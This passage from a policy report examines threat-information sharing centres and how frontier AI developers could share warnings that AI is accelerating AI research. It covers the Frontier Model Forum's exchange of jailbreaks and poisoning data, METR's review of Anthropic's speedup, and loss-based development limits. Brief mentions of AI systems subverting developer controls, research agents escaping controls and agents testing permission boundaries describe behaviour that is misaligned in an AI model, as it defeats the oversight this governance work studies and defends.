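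These results depend on sharing increasing the recipient's sales. If it reduced them, the only outcome in which both firms behaved alike would be that neither shared. Gal-Or and Ghose did not test their model on data either, so it identifies conditions under which rivals could rationally share but does not show how often those conditions hold.

Sharing also happens only once in both models. In practice, ISAC members deal with one another for years, and a member who only takes information can lose goodwill. FS-ISAC gives active contributors a better chance of a seat on the committees that set its threat levels. Some insurers consider ISAC membership when they set terms for local governments, according to Cybersecurity Dive, although this rewards governments for joining even if they share nothing.

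### What happened when MS-ISAC began to charge

MS-ISAC provides a rough test of how much price matters, because membership was free until fees began in June 2025, and the attacks continued after that. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported that the government announced a $10 million cut to its funding in March 2025 and that emergency funds lasted until the end of September.

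About 30 percent of the members remained in June 2026, and more than half of those were members only because 15 states were paying for all their local governments to belong. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, so nearly 500 local bodies lost access. Kentucky left after deciding that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". Price was therefore the main reason members left, but not the only one.

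Federal grants have been an uncertain substitute. The Federal Emergency Management Agency at first barred grant recipients from buying any MS-ISAC services, then in July 2026 allowed them to buy individual services but not bundled memberships, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, has announced that grants can now pay for membership, in its undated *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. Senator Mark Warner has proposed restoring MS-ISAC's own funding.

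MS-ISAC's information seems to have held up much better than its membership. It still collects data from about 400,000 computers and other devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* calls the effect on the nonprofit's intelligence "minimal". Before the cut, the nonprofit had dropped several poor sources, some of them federal. Those federal sources had provided more than 35 percent of its data, but on average less than 2 percent of what they provided was both unique and shareable.

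The nonprofit is trying to sell memberships, so its assessment deserves some caution. Still, if a center can lose most of its members but little of its data, most of those who left probably received information without supplying much. Leaving then hurts them more than it hurts the center, because small governments lose alerts they cannot easily produce themselves.

Member funding has also changed who runs the center. *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026) describes a new interim board that gives members more say over policy and priorities.

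### Trust, and help for small members

Denise Anderson, who heads Health-ISAC, recalled at the RSAC 2026 security conference that banks in FS-ISAC's early days were reluctant to put their names on what they shared, which discouraged others (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). When members could see who was sharing, "they shared more". This complicates the case for anonymity, which protects a nervous member but also hides an example that might persuade others to take part.

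John Denning of FS-ISAC said that trust becomes valuable when members act on it, so his center concentrates on advice they can carry out. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality center worried that automation would fill the channels with poor information and make members lose trust in the centers. AIS had already had a similar problem with quality.

The leaders also described small members relying on large ones. Lindemoen thought big companies almost had a duty to help smaller teams. Anderson said that during the 2012 attacks on American banks, the attackers mistakenly hit a small Midwestern bank that shared its name with a large institution, and FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it restart. Large members are freer to give such help when the recipient doesn't threaten their business. Some of MS-ISAC's smallest members also depend on outside help. Of the 1,592 with annual budgets under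 $25 million, 254 receive free or discounted membership.

### What the figures miss

Defenders of ISACs can reply that these measures miss the attacks ISACs prevent, which are their main achievement. A bank that blocks an attacker's address in time may never learn that it would have been the next victim, so a prevented attack leaves no record. Counts of indicators are a poor substitute for such a record. For example, a third of MS-ISAC's data was nearly useless.

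Much of the sharing is also informal. GAO found that agencies and companies still exchange threat information by email and in person, and AIS's statistics do not count these exchanges. Two security chiefs who met through an ISAC may call each other. Gordon and colleagues left such personal exchanges out of their model, calling them useful but "unpredictable and ephemeral".

This reply is a good reason not to read falling participation as proof of failure, but it does not show that the centers have worked. A center could measure some benefits by routinely recording how far in advance of public warnings it sent its own, and how many recipients acted on each. CRISP's warnings about Volt Typhoon, for example, came before public ones.

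### The conditions for sharing

Sharing among competitors seems to need five conditions. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients can act on the information at once | Repeated AIS audits; nine of GAO's 21 bodies named its absence as an obstacle | Good |
| Sharing costs the sender little | MS-ISAC's losses after it introduced fees; the federal agency that left AIS over security; GAO's interviews | Good |
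| Members deal with one another repeatedly | 20 of GAO's 21 bodies credited strong relationships; ISAC leaders' accounts | Fair, but mostly opinion |
| The members face a common outside attacker | Economic theory; the banks' cooperation in 2012 | Plausible, but untested |
| There are many members | Large groups spread costs and make anonymous senders harder to identify | Weak |

Both fees and the risks of disclosure can discourage organizations from sharing information. MS-ISAC's fees made membership more expensive, while the federal agency that left AIS was worried about the security of its data. A firm that feared a leak or a regulator might stay out of a center even if membership were free.

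It is hard to test whether a common attacker makes firms more willing to share information, because nearly every ISAC has one, which leaves no obvious comparison group. The theoretical case is strong, though, because a firm that gains when its rival is harmed has a reason to stay silent. Whether AI developers have enough of a common interest is a separate question.

The number of participants in an exchange matters less than it appears to. AIS had 105 participants in 2024 but got most of its data from one of them, and MS-ISAC kept most of its data after losing most of its members. A few committed contributors can sustain an exchange, but it may collapse if one of them leaves, as AIS nearly did in 2022.

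## What frontier AI developers already share with each other

In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement to share sensitive safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry nonprofit. This exchange is the closest thing AI developers have to an ISAC, and it restricts how members may use information more tightly than FS-ISAC or IT-ISAC does.

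### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum spent about a year working out with its members' lawyers and technical experts what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in its training data.
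- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and "model autonomy".

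The first two categories resemble what banks share with FS-ISAC. The third has no real counterpart there because it concerns what the sender's own product can do.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity that may have a legitimate or harmful purpose. None of these examples is clearly a report of a dangerous new capability, so members may have used the third category less than the others.

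The Frontier Model Forum did not say how many items members shared or how many of the six contributed. Its later issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), says the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms but does not describe them. Outsiders therefore know even less about how well this exchange works than they do about ISACs.

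The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director told a House subcommittee that all of them were party to the agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). No Chinese developer is a member, and neither is the company behind the Grok models. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and is exploring what it could share with governments.

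### Whether an acceleration warning fits

The agreement could probably carry some acceleration warnings but not others. Suppose a member wanted to send one of these two messages:

- "Our new internal model can plan, run and interpret a week of training experiments without human help."
- "Our models are improving twice as fast as they did a year ago, and most of the gain comes from AI."

The first message describes model autonomy, which the Forum lists as a capability of concern. The second describes the pace of a company's research, which depends on its staff and computing power as well as its models. Only the second shows other developers how much time they may have, yet none of the three categories clearly covers it, and the Forum's announcement and issue brief do not mention AI research speedup.

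A member could argue that the agreement already covers AI research speedup, because the 2025 announcement opens by saying that it covers "capability advances", and the Forum offers model autonomy and the rest only as examples. An AI system that greatly speeds up AI research might well have the potential to cause large-scale harm. But the Forum also stresses that it drew the scope narrowly, to manage key risks to national security and public safety. A company's lawyers would have to approve a message telling five rivals how fast its research is going, and they would probably prefer the narrow reading, partly because of antitrust law. An explicit fourth category would remove the doubt about whether members can share this information under the agreement.

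The issue brief offers some support for adding one. It separates continuous information sharing from incident reporting, which a defined event triggers. An acceleration warning has features of both, since a developer gives it to peers voluntarily but only once research reaches an agreed level. The brief also recommends voluntary sharing of "precursor events", which may matter for safety but are not serious enough for a formal report. A speedup that has not yet harmed anyone fits that description quite well.

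The Forum would also need a different list of recipients. According to the brief, the exchange brings together the teams that build technical solutions to the risks it covers. Those teams can fix a safeguard after learning of a jailbreak, but an acceleration warning that reached only them would repeat the problem American banks had in 2012.

### What recipients may do with the information

Members may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. This makes the contract a limited-use agreement, which restricts what recipients do with information as well as whom they tell. The last column of the table below applies each purpose to an acceleration warning. The responses in that column are plausible readings of the rules, not the Forum's own examples.

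| Permitted use | What the Forum allows | Possible response to a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Better detection of threats and profiles of attackers | Watch for thieves seeking its research methods |
| Safe development of models | Development practices specific to safety | Correct known safety gaps in the models its researchers use |
| Incident response | Plans and countermeasures for safety and security incidents | Prepare for a research agent that escapes its controls |
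| Model evaluations | Tests that identify and reduce safety and security risks | Test whether its own models can automate research |
| Safeguards | Defenses against known methods of attack | Little, unless the warning describes an attack |
| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and independent evaluation | Assign more staff to the oversight of AI research agents |
| Safety guidance development | Internal policies and procedures directly related to safety and security | Require human approval for large experiments designed by AI |
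| Monitoring and detection systems | Detection of anomalous behavior, unauthorized access or misuse | Monitor its research agents more closely |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing gaps in its own systems | Check whether an outsider could steal its newest model |

None of the list's nine headings covers the responses that a sender would fear most. A developer that learned a rival had sped up its research by letting AI design experiments could not respond by moving its own computing power to the same approach. It also could not use the warning to bring forward a product launch, recruit the rival's researchers or decide how many chips to buy. IT-ISAC's terms would permit all of these uses, and FS-ISAC's terms might.

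None of the nine uses explicitly includes slowing down. A company could probably delay a training run or a release under "safety guidance development", if the warning led it to adopt an internal policy that required the delay. But that route is indirect, and delay may be the most important response, so an agreement written for acceleration warnings should list delay as a use.

Two of the permitted uses could also help a recipient compete. By testing whether a model can automate research, the recipient learns about a danger, but its managers also learn which research jobs they can hand over to AI. Safety research could help it compete too. If the recipient responds by having AI agents study how to oversee other AI agents, it will need software that lets agents design experiments, run them and interpret the results. The same software would work for research that makes models more capable. The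 recipient could therefore speed up its own research while following the agreement in good faith.

A member that misused shared information would be hard to catch. The Forum's announcement and issue brief describe no penalty for misuse and no audit of how members use the information. Misuse is less of a concern with a jailbreak, which has few uses beyond repairing safeguards, than it would be with news about a rival's research.

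### The exchange about distillation

The best-known case of cooperation through the Forum concerns adversarial distillation by outsiders. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. It has many legitimate uses, but companies call it adversarial when someone does it on an industrial scale in violation of the provider's terms of service.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. The report relied on people familiar with the matter and called the arrangement a "rare collaboration". In February, each company had publicly described distillation of its models.

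Meserole explained to Congress why the practice worries the developers. The student model acquires much of the teacher's ability but not its safeguards. Foreign rivals can use the practice to speed up their own AI programs, and if they release the resulting models openly, criminals can use them without safeguards.

Competitors can easily share information about distillation. All three companies face the same copiers, and a report mostly describes the copier's behavior. A company that receives a report can immediately search its own traffic for the same pattern and close the accounts responsible. The companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate, since a cheap copy competes with all of them.

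The case supports the economists' prediction that rivals will share more readily when they face a common attacker. But it is only one case, known mainly through anonymous sources, and the companies have not said how many attempts they caught because of each other's reports.

An acceleration warning would have few of these advantages. The sender would be describing itself, and the recipients would have no accounts to close. The companies would still share an interest in keeping outsiders from stealing the methods behind a speedup. If a developer warned the others that its research had become much faster and that they should expect more attempts at theft, they would have something to do immediately. Such a warning would also fit the current agreement better than a speedup factor alone.

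### The government's planned AI-ISAC

In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an AI-ISAC that would share security intelligence across critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration assigned the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office to set it up. The center would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats such as AI-written phishing, autonomous malware and flaws in their models.

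The government does not appear to have launched its AI information sharing center. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said a draft memo was still moving between agencies and that he knew of no timeline. He also said the government did not want to build something too similar to what private companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

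The administration has since opened a different channel, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and the White House launched it in July. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the clearinghouse mirrors the AI-ISAC proposal, though it has a more specific task. Gold Eagle collects reports of software vulnerabilities that AI tools have found, checks them and helps distribute fixes. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that companies should continue to report active attacks elsewhere. Warnings about the pace of AI research would also fall outside Gold Eagle's task.

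The clearinghouse's structure is more relevant to AI developers than its subject. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes how it sends selected reports through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute is a federally funded research center, so it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies. Those rules would suit a trusted intermediary handling developers' research data. But such centers must also fully disclose their affairs to their government sponsor, which for this institute is the defense department. A developer would want to know whether its confidential figures could reach the military that way.

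More recent government work also concerns attacks. On November 12, a White House AI task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears*, 2026). CISA, which had been helping to plan the AI-ISAC, is not on the task force. Experts thought its absence could make cooperation with infrastructure companies harder (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, 2026).

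IT-ISAC's objection that existing centers suffice is persuasive for attacks. IT-ISAC pointed out that nothing prevents the government from sending existing centers intelligence about AI-driven threats today, and that each sector's center can explain what a threat means for that sector. But the objection depends on those centers already doing the work, and no sector's ISAC has the job of tracking how fast AI developers' research is going. It therefore does not count against a channel for acceleration warnings.

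### The Standards Authority and the Shared AI Findings Exchange

Two industry groups proposed new bodies in the second half of 2026. Neither proposal includes acceleration warnings, though each has features that would be useful for such warnings.

The first is a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

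Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

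These tasks could easily fail to cover a research speedup. Faster research is not a safety incident unless the rules define it as one. Tests before release may also come too late, because developers use their newest models in research before releasing them. Certified auditors would be more helpful, since they could check a developer's figures without showing them to its rivals.

If the Standards Authority gained the power to punish its members, it would face the same difficulty as NERC. Developers might hesitate to send an early, uncertain warning to a body that could later penalize them. Meta, a major developer, might also not join. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so a warning sent there would reach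 it.

A much larger group, the NVIDIA-led Open Secure AI Alliance of more than 120 organizations, announced a plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on August 4, 2026. At that point SAFE consisted of a draft and an open request for proposals. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) lists SAFE's draft principles, which include confidential reporting of security incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organizations, and independent governance that no single vendor can control.

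The most useful idea for AI developers is to report near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that these would be the most valuable reports, because an AI agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. He added that such behavior leaves no software flaw to repair. A research speedup can also happen without visible damage, and no patch will fix it.

SAFE is still a poor place for an acceleration warning. It covers security failures, and its backers want to turn reports into guidance that anyone can use. A developer might tell SAFE that a research agent had tried to exceed its permissions, but would be far less willing to tell a group of that size that the agent had doubled the speed of its research.

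### The case for using existing channels

Meserole argued in his testimony that adapting existing channels, including the Forum's exchange and developers' voluntary links with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". He also asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share, and urged that channels favor meaningful information over volume.

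The record of ISACs supports his view that established relationships are valuable and that the quality of shared information matters more than the volume. But he was talking mainly about cybersecurity, and he runs one of the channels he wants to strengthen.

Meserole also told Congress that the cyber abilities of the latest models should not have surprised anyone, because they followed a long public trend. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within roughly a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 percent, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93 percent. If outsiders can forecast progress this well from published scores, developers may not need to warn one another confidentially.

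Such forecasts work only while the pace of progress follows the pattern they assume. An AI research speedup could break that pattern, and the developer would see it in its own records before outsiders saw it in the scores of released models. A private warning would therefore be most valuable when public forecasts were about to fail. Public benchmarks are also becoming less informative. Meserole said models scored so close to the maximum on many cybersecurity tests that the tests could no longer show much improvement.

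Extending the Forum's agreement would probably be the quickest way to create a channel for such warnings. Six developers have already signed it, and it has a secure system for exchanging information and a list of permitted uses. However, the Forum's dependence on industry support would be a greater weakness if it handled acceleration warnings. When a member doesn't report a jailbreak, the others have to find that flaw themselves. If a member didn't report a large speedup, the Forum's staff might have to press one of the companies that support them for information it did not want to give.

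## Deciding when a speedup calls for a warning

The Frontier Model Forum's members could add acceleration warnings to their agreement fairly quickly, but they would first have to decide what should trigger one. A company's engineers may produce code twice as fast long before its models improve twice as fast.

### Signs of automation inside a company

In March 2026, researchers led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organization, proposed more than a dozen metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The metrics would track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving and whether people can still oversee the work. They include tests of models on research tasks, staff surveys, researchers' use of time, headcount and lists of what AI systems have permission to do. No single metric tracks automation perfectly, so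 the researchers recommend reading several together. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while staff were finding more defects in its work, the combination would be more worrying than either change alone.

Chan and colleagues think commercial sensitivity or employees' privacy could justify showing some metrics only to selected recipients, such as outside auditors or key officials. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for four of these metrics, possibly as industry-wide totals. The alternative explanations in the last column below are illustrations added for this report.

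| Metric | What a rise might mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI is starting to direct research as well as carry it out | Staff have begun to count AI drafts that a person approves |
| AI subversion incidents | AI systems more often work against their developer's controls | The company has become better at catching them |
| Share of computing power going to AI-run research | AI is running more of the experiments | One large project has changed the proportions for a few months |
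| Capital share of research spending | Computing is replacing staff | Chips cost more, or the company bought them early |

An industry total would protect each company's figures, but it could hide a sharp rise at one of them. None of the four metrics measures speed, since a developer might hand most of its experiments to AI and learn little from them. The metrics are better suited to explaining a speedup found by other means, especially to judging how much of it AI caused.

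Tom's Hardware reported three figures that Anthropic published in mid-2026. Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–25. Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of how much each new model can speed up training code, the unreleased Mythos Preview made the code run at about 52 times its original speed in April, compared with about three times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

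Each figure would make a poor trigger. More code does not necessarily mean more research, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The success rate can rise only 24 more percentage points, so it will stop registering progress even if the models keep improving. The 52-fold gain comes from one kind of task under test conditions, and a company's real training code may already be efficient, so the company's overall pace will increase by much less.

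### What staff surveys measure

A company can easily ask its researchers how much faster AI makes them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey, along with internal tests and monitoring, to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

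METR's doubt came partly from its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

Respondents may also mean different things by the same figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a reported fourfold gain as very unlikely if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it, including meetings, reading and thinking. An engineer who answers "four times" may mean only that coding goes four times as fast.

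Even an accurate answer would describe labor, which is only one ingredient of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much more productive researchers would have to be for a company's models to improve twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Better models come from better algorithms and from more training compute, the computing power used to train them. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
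2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model, research output equals the square root of labor multiplied by the square root of computing power. Without extra computing power, doubling output therefore takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the gain in labor has to keep growing, and after several months it might need to be about 10 times.

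Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain, though it is close to the gain of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff had informally reported. If her estimate is right, a staff survey could accurately show a gain of 12 times while a capability index accurately shows a gain of 2. A warning triggered when staff feel twice as productive would also come far too early. In the same model, doubling labor makes algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup in overall AI progress is smaller still.

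### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion. A language model begins its training by learning to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts new text, so lower is better. Researchers often express this as perplexity or log-perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's measurements going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. This is a useful precedent for a warning channel because a leading developer decided that it could publicly reveal the pace of one part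 of its research without revealing its methods.

Pachocki also proposed "common limits" on development, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit to stop at a first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a specific milestone. His example was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length, including Pachocki's expectation that "further transformative capabilities" will appear as log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7. He did not know what those capabilities would be, and warned that developers may not be testing for them.

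Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models in OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. At the new rate, log-perplexity falls as far in five months as it previously did in three years.

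By this measure OpenAI's speedup factor is about 7, but other developers could not tell from the curve how much of that was due to AI. A larger training run or a good idea from a human researcher also lowers loss. Pachocki recommends perplexity because it tracks general intelligence "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", which makes it useful for a safety limit but less suitable for a warning that AI is accelerating research. The period of faster progress is also less than a year long, so a few unusual models could account for much of the speedup.

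Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he had three objections to basing a limit on it. A Japanese news site summarized these objections in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

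His first objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns to solve problems and write code. The figures below, from oaoage, compare loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
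| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A warning based on loss would not go out if AI researchers found a much better way to do reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

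Kaplan also objected that a developer can change the number by adjusting how it trains the model or how it formats the test. Finally, he worried that a limit on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports Anthropic's further worry that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

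Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Oaoage notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Davidmanheim pointed out that models also divide text into pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.75. Under a common limit of 0.8, only the second company would have to stop. Dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still need to agree on the test text.

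Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others. An acceleration warning would have to be based on the measure of research speedup, which METR had tried to estimate at Anthropic a month earlier.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also shared its own analyses of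 AI speedup and its forecasts for a future model. METR called the access unprecedented, but it had limits. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the growth of AECI scores since October 2025.

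| Estimate | Speedup factor |
|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A factor of 1.9 means Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. METR gave two possible reasons why the factor is only 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

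METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

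Outsiders would have struggled to find this out. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks). He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If other developers were also underestimating the speedup, a confidential warning could have corrected their forecasts.

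Readers can check very little of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted evidence. It warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them.

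The redactions show fairly clearly what a developer would be willing to disclose. Anthropic let the public see a speedup factor, an interval and a rough share for AI, but not the material that would show a competitor how to match its pace. An acceleration warning could contain the same three things, but its recipients would have to trust whoever had seen the withheld material, just as METR admits that the public now has to trust METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

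That trust depends partly on METR's independence. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. An intermediary with a contractual right to finish such checks would be in a stronger position.

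METR listed ways it could be wrong in either direction. AI might be closer to automating the research than METR thought, or progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on a growing number of benchmarks. A faster pace on tasks with clear right answers may not carry over to messier work.

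### What Anthropic's threshold measures

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that this was relative to the speed of the work without AI. METR read a less definite, private version of the report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

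METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that it was "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgments can be true because the threshold is meant to give notice before the danger becomes serious.

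The threshold comes from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra summarizes the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" by AI when it meets two conditions:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much to AI research.
- Anthropic can plausibly attribute this to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

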